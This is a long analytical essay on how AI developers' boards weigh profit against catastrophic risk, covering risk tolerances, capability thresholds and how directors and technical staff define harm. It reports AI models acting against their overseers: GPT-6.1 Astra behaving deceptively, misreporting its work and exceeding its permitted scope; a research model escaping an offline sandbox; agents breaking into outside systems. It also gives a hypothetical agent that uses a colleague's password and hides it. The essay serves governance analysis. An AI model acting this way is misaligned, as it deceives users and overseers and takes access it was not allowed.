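| | Release now | Release in 60 days |
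| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra profit | $8 billion | None |
| Chance of catastrophe | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Expected harm | $1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Extra profit minus expected harm | $7 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| Within the board's tolerance | No | Yes |

If the board nets gains against losses, it should release the model now, because waiting avoids $0.9 billion of expected harm but costs $8 billion, a net loss of $7.1 billion. But the board's risk tolerance requires it to wait, because the chance of catastrophe is ten times the limit.

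Netting favours an immediate release by a wide margin, and would still favour it if the chance of catastrophe were 0.8%, or if the harm were $8 trillion. A board that used only this measure would accept a danger 80 times its own limit.

The calculation requires a price for human life. US agencies use about $13 million per death, which makes $1 trillion equivalent to about 77,000 deaths. If the harm consisted entirely of deaths, releasing now would cause about 69 more deaths, on average, than waiting, and the company would gain $116 million for each additional death.

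People who favour netting can say that governments make such comparisons all the time. An agency would normally refuse to order a road improvement that cost $116 million for each life it saved, because the same money could save more people elsewhere. But the $13 million figure comes largely from studies of how much extra pay workers accept for slightly more dangerous jobs. Those workers choose the danger and receive the money, while the people in the example have agreed to nothing and the $8 billion will not be spent on saving them.

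Netting gains against losses doesn't always favour the riskier choice. At the same price per life, the deaths of all 8 billion people would count as a loss of about $100 quadrillion. If the catastrophe in the example were human extinction, the extra expected harm from releasing now would be more than $90 trillion, making the $8 billion trivial. The answer depends almost entirely on the worst outcome the board is willing to include, which is also the outcome it knows least about.

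Netting also treats a 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $1 billion. That is reasonable for small losses, because good and bad luck even out over many decisions, but some losses are too large to even out. If a developer took a 0.1% chance of catastrophe with each of 100 releases, it would have a 9.5% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. At 0.01% per release, the chance would be about 1%. Profits from the other releases would not bring the victims back, and a bad enough catastrophe would prevent any further releases.

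A board could keep a single measure and give large harms extra weight. In the example, it would wait if it counted each dollar of public harm as about nine dollars of profit. That weight may be sensible, but neither ISO nor COSO specifies one, so a board that wanted the $8 billion could justify not waiting by choosing a weight of eight.

### Setting the limit first

Many directors would prefer to use both methods, one after the other. Guy Gecht, who chairs the board of Logitech, a maker of computer accessories, said in McKinsey's *The board’s role in managing emerging AI risks* that a board should make sure the company moves fast enough to benefit from AI, with "clear guardrails where failure is unacceptable". He was talking about companies that use AI and how boards oversee them for shareholders, but the approach could also work for developers. The standards allow this. Under ISO 31000,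 organisations should establish the amount and type of risk that "may or may not be taken".

The board would first reject every option whose chance of catastrophe exceeds its tolerance, however profitable, and then net gains against losses among the rest. In the example, it would reject releasing now. Suppose the company could also wait 120 days, which would cut the chance of catastrophe further, to 0.005%. Both delays are within the limit, so the board may compare them. The second 60 days would cost another $8 billion and avoid only $50 million of expected harm, so the board would release the model after the first 60.

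The limit hides the trade-off between money and lives but does not remove it. Somebody chose 0.01% rather than 0.1%, and by refusing $8 billion to avoid 69 expected deaths, the board has in effect put a price of at least $116 million on a life. Fixing the limit beforehand is still useful, because directors who choose it before they know what a release is worth cannot adjust it to suit a particular gain. Kaplan and Mikes describe how companies learn to tolerate small failures until they treat early warnings as false alarms, and a written limit makes that drift easier to see.

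The board needs to limit the total risk over a year or longer. With a limit of 0.01% per release, a company could comply 100 times and still accumulate a 1% chance of catastrophe. The board also needs estimates precise enough to distinguish 0.1% from 0.01%, which nobody can yet provide with much confidence for AI. Managers who want to release a model will be tempted to find a reason why the true figure is just below the limit. These problems are serious, but imprecise estimates are also a problem for netting gains against losses, which uses the same figures.

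### What delay costs the public

In the example so far, the only downside of waiting is lost profit. Delay can also harm the public, which makes a rule that ignores "expected gain" harder to defend.

The simplest reason is that people have to wait for the benefits. If the model would help doctors save 500 lives a year, a 60-day delay would lead to about 82 deaths. That is more than the 69 deaths that waiting would prevent on average, so a board that cared only about saving lives would release the model now. Drug regulation raises the same problem. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that a stricter American drug law of 1962 had sharply reduced the number of new medicines, and that patients had lost more from this than they had gained in protection.

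Defenders of a limit can distinguish morally between causing harm and failing to provide a benefit. A developer that releases a dangerous model exposes people to risk without their consent, whereas a developer that waits leaves them as they were. The law generally follows this distinction, and few people think a company is obliged to release its next product by a certain date. But this defence is awkward for a developer whose mission is to benefit humanity, since such a developer can hardly disregard 82 preventable deaths.

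A staged release is often better than either choice. The company could give the model to hospitals at once and to everyone else in 60 days. Anthropic similarly first offered Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity abilities, through a limited-access programme, The Straits Times reported. This approach doesn't work for benefits that depend on millions of people having the model, but it weakens the case for immediate general release.

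The argument from delay also weakens as the possible catastrophe grows. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that reaching an advanced future sooner has enormous value. But he concluded that, if the aim is to maximize total good over all time, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today would accept much less delay, because many of them would die waiting.

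Developers more often defend speed by pointing to their rivals. Suppose that waiting makes a less careful company more likely to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing the same $1 trillion of harm. If waiting raises the chance of that release by more than 9 percentage points, the public is safer if the careful company releases now. Neither option would then keep the overall danger within the 0.01% limit, so the board would have to choose the less dangerous one.

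The reasoning is valid, but each of its assumptions is convenient for a company that wants to release its model. An early release may make the rival hurry instead of holding back. The rival's directors may also believe that theirs is the careful company. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly to pursue their own view of AI safety, and OpenAI's leaders presumably did not conclude that theirs was the careless company. If two similar companies each release early for fear of the other, the public faces about a 0.2% chance of catastrophe instead of 0.02%. A board that hears this argument should ask for evidence that a particular rival would behave differently, and ask whether the two companies, or a government, could arrange for both to wait.

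In its Charter, a statement of its principles, OpenAI makes an unusual commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project with compatible values that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. This would remove the pressure to race against a careful rival, but it doesn't apply to careless rivals, the kind managers are most likely to mention.

### Three answers in use

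Anthropic and OpenAI have each had to address how gains and safety fit together, and their answers would lead to different discussions of the 60-day delay.

The first is the balancing duty of a public benefit corporation. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic has warned investors that this duty may lead it to postpone or give up opportunities. The directors in the example could therefore weigh the $8 billion against the danger to the public. The duty doesn't set how much weight each should get, so they could defend either decision, including a cautious one that an ordinary company might struggle to justify.

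OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, but on safety and security its directors may consider only the mission. That rule comes from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October. Delaware's attorney general obtained a matching condition and finished her review the next day, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

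In the example, this rule takes the $8 billion out of the calculation. If nothing else favoured an early release, the directors would have to wait. But the mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so benefits to the public still count. Directors could release the model now because of the 82 lives, or because they feared a careless rival. They might also argue that the mission needs the revenue, since OpenAI can't guide the technology if it falls behind. That argument would bring the stockholders' interests back into the calculation as a way of serving the mission. The rule changes whose gains the board may count, but it doesn't limit how much danger the board may accept in return.

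What directors can take into account also depends on what counts as a safety or security issue. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by advocates who had criticised OpenAI's restructuring, points out that the company has never published its interpretation. The review mentions a rumour that Astra, then OpenAI's forthcoming model, used a technique that made it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. The directors could consider the savings if OpenAI classed such a choice as engineering, but not if it classed it as a safety issue.

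The advocates rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule, citing incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July 2026, OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Commercial pressure could explain the quick restart, but so could an honest mistake about the danger. A rule about what directors may consider is hard to enforce from outside because the same decision can follow from a permitted reason or a forbidden one. Some evidence also favours OpenAI, as Zico Kolter, who chairs its Safety and Security Committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested two delays to models and had met no pushback.

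Anthropic has also suggested that the conflict may be smaller than it looks. In a draft of its prospectus, it described a culture in which "frontier AI capability and safety are mutually reinforcing". This view has some merit, because researchers need capable models to study the dangers of capable models, and customers prefer systems that behave predictably. Kaplan and Mikes made a related point about companies in general in a later paper, *Risk Management*, where they rejected the fear that risk management must stifle innovation.

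Yet according to the same draft, Anthropic chose not to develop "commercially attractive offerings" such as image and video generators, so that it could devote its computing power to research and safety. This is compatible with the claim that capability and safety support each other, because that claim is about capability rather than revenue. A company can improve both its models and its safety research by giving up a profitable product. In the 60-day example, however, the model already exists and its capability is not in question. The directors are choosing between money now and better safeguards later, and the claim does not help them choose.

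## What directors and technical staff count as harm

Directors have to agree on what safeguards should prevent before they can choose between money now and better safeguards later. If a model produces a false report of its work in a test, a director may see a product fault while a safety researcher sees a danger to the public. They may disagree because some people speak of harm only after somebody has suffered damage, while others do so as soon as damage becomes possible. The two groups may also have different victims in mind.

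### From hazard to loss

Safety engineers distinguish possible damage from actual damage. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a model that can write malicious software. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. An incident is an event that breaches a safety or security limit, and a loss is damage that somebody suffered.

The same event can be both an incident and a near miss. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model designed to work offline exploited a flaw in the system that looks up internet addresses and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the training run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The model broke a security limit, but no damage has been reported.

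A loss can also happen without an incident. If a company replaces its call-centre staff with a chatbot that works as intended, the staff lose their wages even though nobody has broken a limit.

When a model misbehaves in a simulation cut off from the outside world, it cannot hurt anyone, so the test reveals a hazard but is not a near miss. The same behavior on a live system would be at least a near miss.

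### Surveys of directors and studies of company filings

The available surveys of directors cover companies in general, not AI developers. The National Association of Corporate Directors (NACD), an American membership body, surveyed 132 directors of listed companies in June 2026. AI was among the top five business issues for 65% of them, up from 27% in early 2025 and ahead of economic conditions (52%) and cybersecurity (43%), according to Associations Now's *AI, Cybersecurity Top Board Concerns* (2026). An "issue" can be an opportunity or a danger, so these answers measure attention rather than worry. In NACD's larger annual survey, only 9% of respondents who gave a sector worked with information technology or communications companies (NACD, 2026). Most of the others probably know AI as something their company buys rather than develops.

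Annual reports to the SEC give a better idea of what companies fear. *New Study* (2025), by the business research group The Conference Board, covers the reports that S&P 500 companies had filed by 15 August 2025. 72% of the companies named AI as a material risk, up from 12% in 2023. Damage to reputation was the most common concern, at 38%, followed by cybersecurity at 20%. In addition, 45 companies cited failed AI projects, 42 cited mistakes in front of customers, and 40 expected AI to make cyberattacks worse. By the end of 2025, the share naming AI as a risk had reached 83%, according to The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026).

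The accounting firm EY found similar concerns among the largest American companies. It studied 80 members of the Fortune 100 (Morrison, 2025, *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends*), and 36% of them listed AI as a separate risk factor, up from 14% a year earlier (Niemann, 2025, *Cyber and AI Oversight Disclosures*). The new entries covered regulation, cyberattacks, disrupted operations, reputation, consumer expectations and technical difficulties. About 40% had made a board committee responsible for AI, usually the audit committee. Companies that chose a different committee tended to describe its work more fully, including whether they used AI ethically.

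Everything in these lists is a possible future event, so directors do consider threats to the company's finances before a loss occurs. Injury to outsiders appears mainly as a cause of bad publicity, lawsuits or new rules. But companies write these reports, like prospectuses, for investors, and directors may care about harms that the reports leave out.

The Conference Board reports similar results from a survey of 130 executives. When asked which AI risks were most significant to their company, 58% chose cybersecurity and data breaches, 33% privacy, 28% operational problems and 27% legal liability. The respondents were not directors. They appear to be the governance, sustainability and citizenship executives that *AI Governance* (Morrison, 2026) describes.

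Lack of expertise may also lead directors to focus on losses. They need some technical knowledge to see why a model's behaviour in a test matters, but not to understand a lawsuit. In 2025, S&P 500 companies disclosed AI expertise for only 2.7% of their directors. The roughly 600 directors in PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026) identified AI as the leading challenge to their boards' capabilities.

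In a Board Intelligence survey of directors and senior executives, 41% said their board spends at least half its meeting time on past performance, according to Associations Now. In a 2025 survey described in NACD's *Governance Research*, only 6% of the 146 respondents said their board had set metrics for management's reports on AI.

Some directors reason from hazards and near misses. In McKinsey's panel discussion, Guy Gecht described how a faulty software update at another company caused a global computer outage in 2024. He then asked colleagues on two boards how their companies could avoid the same thing. Deneen DeFiore, head of information security at United Airlines and a director of the software company Blackbaud, pointed out that AI affects safety in air travel. People who run airlines have long had to think about passengers' deaths, so the industry a director knows may shape what they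 count as harm as much as the role of director does.

### Statements from AI researchers and employees

AI developers' staff have gone much further in public. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The hazard they described was AI doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and they wanted governments to act before it caused a loss.

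Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the decade above 10% and wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026).

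Many headlines left out Hubinger's caveat that current models pose little risk. He was concerned about future systems that can improve themselves. As State of AI notes, his figure is a considered guess rather than a measurement, and some serious researchers put the chance near zero.

Surveys reach people who don't write open letters. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the question's wording, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Much of their concern was about less extreme harm. For instance, 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 71% thought the same about worsening economic inequality. The survey took place in 2023, before AI agents were common,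 and most respondents did not work at frontier developers.

Researchers vary in how well they know the arguments. In Severin Field's *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals might all seek things like money, computing power and protection from being switched off. The least concerned experts tended to know the least about such ideas. Knowledge could cause concern, or worried people could read more about safety.

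### Five cases

These five cases show where the groups differ. Nobody seems to have surveyed directors or technical staff about them, so the table is inferred from the surveys, filings, safety frameworks and decisions described in this section.

| Case | What has happened | Where directors in general start | Where technical staff start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A model misreports its work in tests | Hazard | When a product or customer may suffer | At the hazard |
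| An agent enters another company's systems | Incident | At the incident | At the incident, or at signs that the model might do it |
| A chatbot worsens a teenager's mental health | Loss | At the loss, or the threat of a lawsuit | At the hazard in product testing, though most safety frameworks leave it out |
| A model could help make a weapon | Hazard | Rarely discussed | At the hazard |
| People lose their jobs to AI | Loss without an incident | When the company may lack skilled staff | Concern in surveys, but outside safety frameworks |

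### A model that misreports its work: GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October 2026. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The Wall Street Journal had reported the decision earlier that day.

OpenAI found the problems in its own tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes inaccurately described what it had done. It also went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back for instructions. Mint adds that it relied on external tools when that was unsafe. None of these accounts mentions anyone harmed by the model. OpenAI therefore acted on a hazard, or on near misses if some of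 the external tools were live services.

GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models at complex tasks without human help, according to *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra* in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between "staying within scope" and "avoiding laziness in terms of how the model actually pursues tasks" in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. A lazy model gives up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models, but it was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what it had done.

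The two aims conflict because the same persistence can be useful or dangerous. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program, and the agent finds that it doesn't have permission to open a database. It can stop and ask, which delays the work, or look for another way in. Training that rewards finished tasks makes the second choice more likely. If the agent uses a colleague's saved password and reports only that the program now works, the misreporting makes the overreach worse, because the user has no reason to suspect anything and so can't correct it.

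News outlets disagreed about how final OpenAI's decision was. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, calls it a delay, while most others wrote that OpenAI had shelved or scrapped the release. Both descriptions are partly accurate. According to 24 Chasa, OpenAI gave up this version but planned to build later GPT-6 models on the same base model. The decision was separate from the training pause OpenAI had announced the week before.

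Withholding the model on the eve of OpenAI's annual developer conference was commercially awkward, which suggests that the concern was real. But AI executives were also due to meet President Trump the next day, when a show of caution might have been useful. Jain's published statements give no figure for the "bar", so outsiders cannot tell how far the model fell short. According to Beaumont, the concerns came from OpenAI's researchers. The press accounts do not mention what the directors thought.

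A director with no interest in AI safety could have reached the same decision, because customers dislike software that misleads them. But if customers preferred a persistent model and didn't mind an occasional false report, a director thinking about sales would favour release, while a researcher would still worry about what the same habits might lead to in a more capable model.

### An agent that enters another company's systems

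Directors and technical staff agree most about unauthorised access. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, both groups recognised that something had gone wrong without needing evidence of financial damage. Anthropic also disclosed in July 2026 that Claude had "gained unauthorized access" to outside organisations during testing, CBS News reports. Directors have dealt with break-ins for years. Among EY's large companies, 78% assign cybersecurity to the audit committee and 58% run exercises such as simulated attacks, according to Niemann.

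Board oversight of cybersecurity mostly assumes that the company is the victim. The Conference Board counted 17 companies concerned about data breaches and 18 concerned about weaknesses at their suppliers. The SEC's disclosure rule likewise defines a cybersecurity incident by danger to the company's own systems and information. But an AI developer can also be the source of an attack, and an audit committee that asked only about intrusions into the company's systems could overlook an intrusion by the company's own model.

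The groups may also draw different lessons from a break-in. A computer security specialist would want to fix the vulnerability that the agent used. An alignment researcher would ask why the agent used it, because the same model may find a different vulnerability next time. Rich Isenberg, the McKinsey partner who moderated the panel with Gecht, compared an agent to a two-year-old who walks down a hallway as told but draws on the walls. He advised boards to learn of such behaviour before it spreads through the organisation.

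### A chatbot that worsens a teenager's mental health

Some harm from AI products may already have happened. A Californian teenager killed himself in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death. A director of an ordinary company would count this among the mistakes by consumer products that 42 companies in the Conference Board's study described as a threat to their reputation.

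Many of the documents that technical staff use to define dangerous AI leave out a single death because it falls far below their thresholds for harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers harm to thousands of people or vast economic damage. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework in September 2025, but only where it could cause harm on a severe scale.

*The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) quotes Zico Kolter, the chair of OpenAI's SSC, telling the Associated Press, "Very much we're not just talking about existential concerns here." He included the theft of model weights, agents that leak data by accident, and help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. He also included "the impact to people's mental health" and the effects of interacting with the models, which makes his view of harm broader than that of the company's main safety framework.

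Kolter is an unusual director because he also runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. The framework also omits some of what technical staff care about. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI promised to test future models for emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to the chatbot.

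OpenAI also indefinitely halted a plan for a sexually explicit version of ChatGPT before releasing it, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*. Employees and investors had worried about risks to minors and unhealthy emotional dependence. OpenAI wanted long-term research on the effects, for which there was little hard data.

### A model that could help make a weapon but has not

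Technical staff treat this hazard as a reason to act. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of the model it later withheld. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI took these steps without waiting for evidence that the model could do serious damage or that anyone had used it to do so.

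A hazard of this kind does not always stop a release. OpenAI later confirmed the "critical" rating but released GPT-6 Astra anyway, with safeguards against misuse. A few weeks later, it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved. A dangerous ability may be acceptable if safeguards prevent people from misusing it, but those safeguards offer less protection if the model ignores its instructions.

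The common categories in the filing studies do not include helping someone make a weapon. Few companies outside the AI industry sell anything that could help with this, so their directors have had little reason to think about it. A director who joins an AI developer's board from a bank or a retailer would have to learn to treat a test result as a warning, even when there is no victim, claim or cost.

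### Lost jobs

Executives expect AI to disrupt work, but boards mostly discuss this in terms of whether the company will have the right workers, rather than what happens to the ones it no longer needs. In the Conference Board's survey, 75% of executives expected large-scale disruption to employment within three years, 41% thought AI would worsen inequality, and 80% expected lasting gains in productivity. NACD's *Survey Analysis* (2026) reports that fewer than half of boards had reviewed how AI and the resulting workforce changes would affect their talent strategy and their ability to carry out plans.

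Safety frameworks leave out job losses too. If AI eliminated 5 million jobs that paid $60,000 a year, workers would lose $300 billion in annual wages, as much as the economic damage in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself, and a company can automate an office without any of these.

Lost jobs arguably deserve different treatment from other harms. Economists distinguish damage that destroys something, such as pollution, from losses caused by changes in prices and wages, because somebody else usually gains from those changes. A worker's lost salary may become lower prices for customers or higher profits for shareholders, but that doesn't help the worker unless someone passes on part of the gain.

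### Whether any study compares the two groups

No public study appears to compare directors and technical staff at the same AI developer. Comparing the NACD surveys with *Pacing the Frontier* is a poor substitute, because the people they cover differ in industry as well as role. Directors of OpenAI may think more like OpenAI's researchers than like directors of an insurance company. An open letter also reflects only the views of people who chose to sign it, and colleagues who disagree may stay silent.

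At Anthropic, Hubinger wrote plainly that AI could kill everyone, while the prospectus that the company's directors signed the following month mostly connected such dangers to its business. State of AI had predicted this "translation" before the filing. But Hubinger was writing on social media and the directors were writing for investors, so the contrast is weak evidence of what they would tell each other in private.

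A study could give directors and technical staff at several developers the same short cases, changing only how far the incident went or who stood to be harmed. If directors reacted to a near miss only when the company might have lost money, the two groups would differ in whose harm they count. If directors ignored near misses no matter who was at risk, the groups would differ in when they count an event as harm.

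### Disagreements about words, facts and values

Some disagreements are about what words mean, and a board can settle these easily. "Critical" in OpenAI's cyber rating describes what a model can do, but a director may take it to mean an emergency is under way. Reports to the board could state whether each item is a hazard, near miss, incident or loss, and who it might harm. For GPT-6.1 Astra, the entry might read "hazard found in tests; users and outsiders exposed; no known loss".

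Disagreements about facts need better evidence. *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Mint reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found GPT-6 Astra more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Both findings may be correct, because a model can improve on average while getting worse in one kind of situation. Directors would need to know which tests resemble how customers will use the model. The mental health case also involves a factual dispute about how often a chatbot makes a vulnerable person worse and how often that person would have been in danger anyway.

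Probability estimates are also about facts, but they don't determine how much a danger matters. Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction corresponds to 800 million expected deaths. A director who put the chance at 1 in 10,000, a thousand times lower, would still expect 800,000 deaths. That director would need a further reason to treat the danger as unimportant, such as a policy of ignoring very small or speculative probabilities. Other directors could reject that policy while accepting the same estimate.

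People who agree on definitions and forecasts can still disagree about values. A director and a researcher could accept the same estimate of how many workers will lose their jobs but disagree about whether the company has harmed them. They could also agree that a model helps a million users finish their work and leaves a few in a worse mental state, but disagree about whether to release it. More testing would not bring them closer to agreement, so the board would have to decide how much weight each kind of harm deserves.

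## How much risk is acceptable and how it is measured

Once a board has decided which harms matter, it must set how much of each it can accept and how to tell when the company is close to that limit. Its risk appetite describes in general terms the risks it will take. A risk tolerance is the limit that a given risk may not pass, whatever the expected gain. A capability threshold applies that limit to what a model can do, and a warning indicator is a measurement, such as a test score, that shows a limit is near.

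### From appetite to warning indicator

A developer's risk tolerance should follow from its risk appetite. For example, the directors of a hypothetical developer might be willing to risk a lot of money to build the most capable models, but want almost no risk of mass death. This appetite is too vague to settle a disagreement about a release, so they set a tolerance of no more than 0.001 expected disasters a year from the company's models, or one every thousand years. They define a disaster as an attack that kills more than 1,000 people.

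To turn the risk tolerance into a capability threshold, staff need a scenario for how the harm would happen. Suppose they expect 20 capable groups a year to try to build a biological weapon with the model's help. If the company had no safeguards, the model could turn at most one attempt in 20,000 from a failure into a success without exceeding the tolerance. A model that helps attackers more than that has crossed the threshold.

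Nobody can directly measure a risk of one in 20,000, so staff look for a test score that corresponds to it. Experts might judge that a model poses that level of risk when it solves 60% of a set of laboratory problems. The company could then set its warning indicator at 50% to leave time to build safeguards.

Campos and colleagues call a test score of this kind a key risk indicator. They pair it with a key control indicator, which measures how well the safeguards work. The risk tolerance and the model's capability together determine the minimum standard the safeguards must meet, and any two of these three determine the third. If a model becomes twice as useful to attackers and the tolerance stays the same, the safeguards can let through only half as many attackers. They write that, in practice, developers have few safeguards against the worst dangers, so developers can mainly vary the capability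 of their models.

The links between these steps depend on expert judgement. Campos and colleagues suggest Delphi surveys, in which experts give estimates, see each other's answers and revise their own. For example, the experts might estimate which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malware into an S&P 500 company rose by 10 percentage points.

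A company that never sets a risk tolerance still has an implicit one. If it releases a model whose safeguards leave 0.01 expected disasters a year, it has accepted that level of risk, even if no one calculated it.

### Numerical limits in aviation and nuclear power

The US Federal Aviation Administration expects each kind of catastrophic failure to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Campos and colleagues convert to about 114,000 years of continuous flight. Regulators derived this limit from past records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours, with roughly a tenth caused by the aircraft's own systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so they set a limit of one per 10 million flight hours for all system failures together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the limit equally among them.

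Nuclear regulators also start with harm to people and work back to something an engineer can estimate. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of accidental death, which came to an added risk of about one in 2 million a year. As a stand-in, the commission uses the frequency of damage to the reactor's core, which should be less than once in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers estimate this with event trees, which trace an initial fault to its possible consequences, and fault trees, which trace a failure back to its causes.

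Both the aviation and nuclear industries have misjudged risk. Boeing assumed that pilots of its 737 MAX would respond within seconds if a flight-control system misfired. They didn't, and two crashes killed 346 people. Cores have melted in at least five power reactors worldwide in roughly 20,000 reactor-years, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years, although four of the five were outside the United States.

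AI developers would find limits on acceptable risk harder to apply than aircraft makers do. Engineers can observe how quickly aircraft parts wear out over millions of hours of use. But attackers look for weaknesses in an AI model that the tests missed, and each new model may differ from the last in ways that make old records a poor guide.

### Arguments over a number for AI

Campos and colleagues want developers to express risk tolerance as a probability and a severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to quantify, they would accept a scenario with a probability, such as a 10% yearly limit on the chance that a model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They also want developers to justify any departure from the norms of other industries, for instance with a cost-benefit analysis, and the 10% limit in their example would need substantial justification under that standard.

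The main argument for a numerical risk limit is that outsiders can see when a company changes it. A company that promises only to keep risk "acceptable" can accept more each year without changing the wording of its promise.

The main argument against setting a risk limit is that the estimates are too poor to compare with it. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk on the code that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, Campos (2025) explained that the code asks for risk estimates but allows ranges, such as a chance of "somewhere between like 1 and 10%" that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. If a board's limit were 3%, that estimate would not show whether the company was within it. The directors would have to decide beforehand which end of the range counts.

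Campos thought some developers probably made such risk estimates internally, but that none published them, for public-relations reasons. A company that announced a yearly limit of 0.1% on the chance of killing thousands of people would attract press coverage and give plaintiffs evidence to use in court. Campos expected the estimates to reach governments but not the public. Directors of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, however, can ask for the figures their companies prepare under the code, which all five had signed by August 2025.

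In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that companies set numerical limits on risk and use them to help choose capability thresholds, but base release decisions mainly on the capability thresholds, which they can measure more reliably. This seems right for now, because it keeps an uncertain risk estimate from deciding a release on its own while still requiring the company to explain how it chose its thresholds.

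### Capability thresholds without a stated tolerance

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish capability thresholds, but none of their frameworks gives a numerical tolerance for harm to the public. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found the same across the industry. It scored 12 developers on 65 criteria, and every one got less than 25% for defining a risk tolerance. The researchers did the work at SaferAI, which also wrote the benchmark and, as Campos mentioned, co-wrote one of the frameworks they scored, that of the Emirati company G42. But anyone can check this finding by looking in the frameworks for a numerical tolerance.

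OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of the three areas it tracks. In biology, a model is High if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or can carry out the whole process without a human. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and a Critical model needs such safeguards during development too. The framework defines severe harm numerically but sets no numerical limit on how likely that harm may be.

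OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's and the EU's rules, and published it in May 2026. In it, the company commits to estimating both the severity and the probability of most of the harms covered. The remaining risk must be within "acceptable levels" after allowing for a safety margin, but OpenAI does not give the levels. The one margin it describes is that it has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule that out.

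Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one unusually exact threshold, for when AI research counts as automated. A model meets it if Anthropic's models could replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or if they plausibly cause AI progress to double in speed. If a normal year makes training 9 times more effective, a year at double speed would make it 81 times more effective, because the gains multiply. The policy gives no comparable figure for how much risk Anthropic will accept once a model reaches the threshold. Instead, the company explains in regular Risk Reports whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, which raises the problems of offsetting losses with gains.

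Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* pairs these levels with early-warning tests, whose alert thresholds are meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level.

| Framework | What triggers stronger safeguards | How much risk may remain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | High or Critical ability in three areas | "Sufficiently" minimised |
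| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Tiers of ability | "Acceptable levels", after a safety margin |
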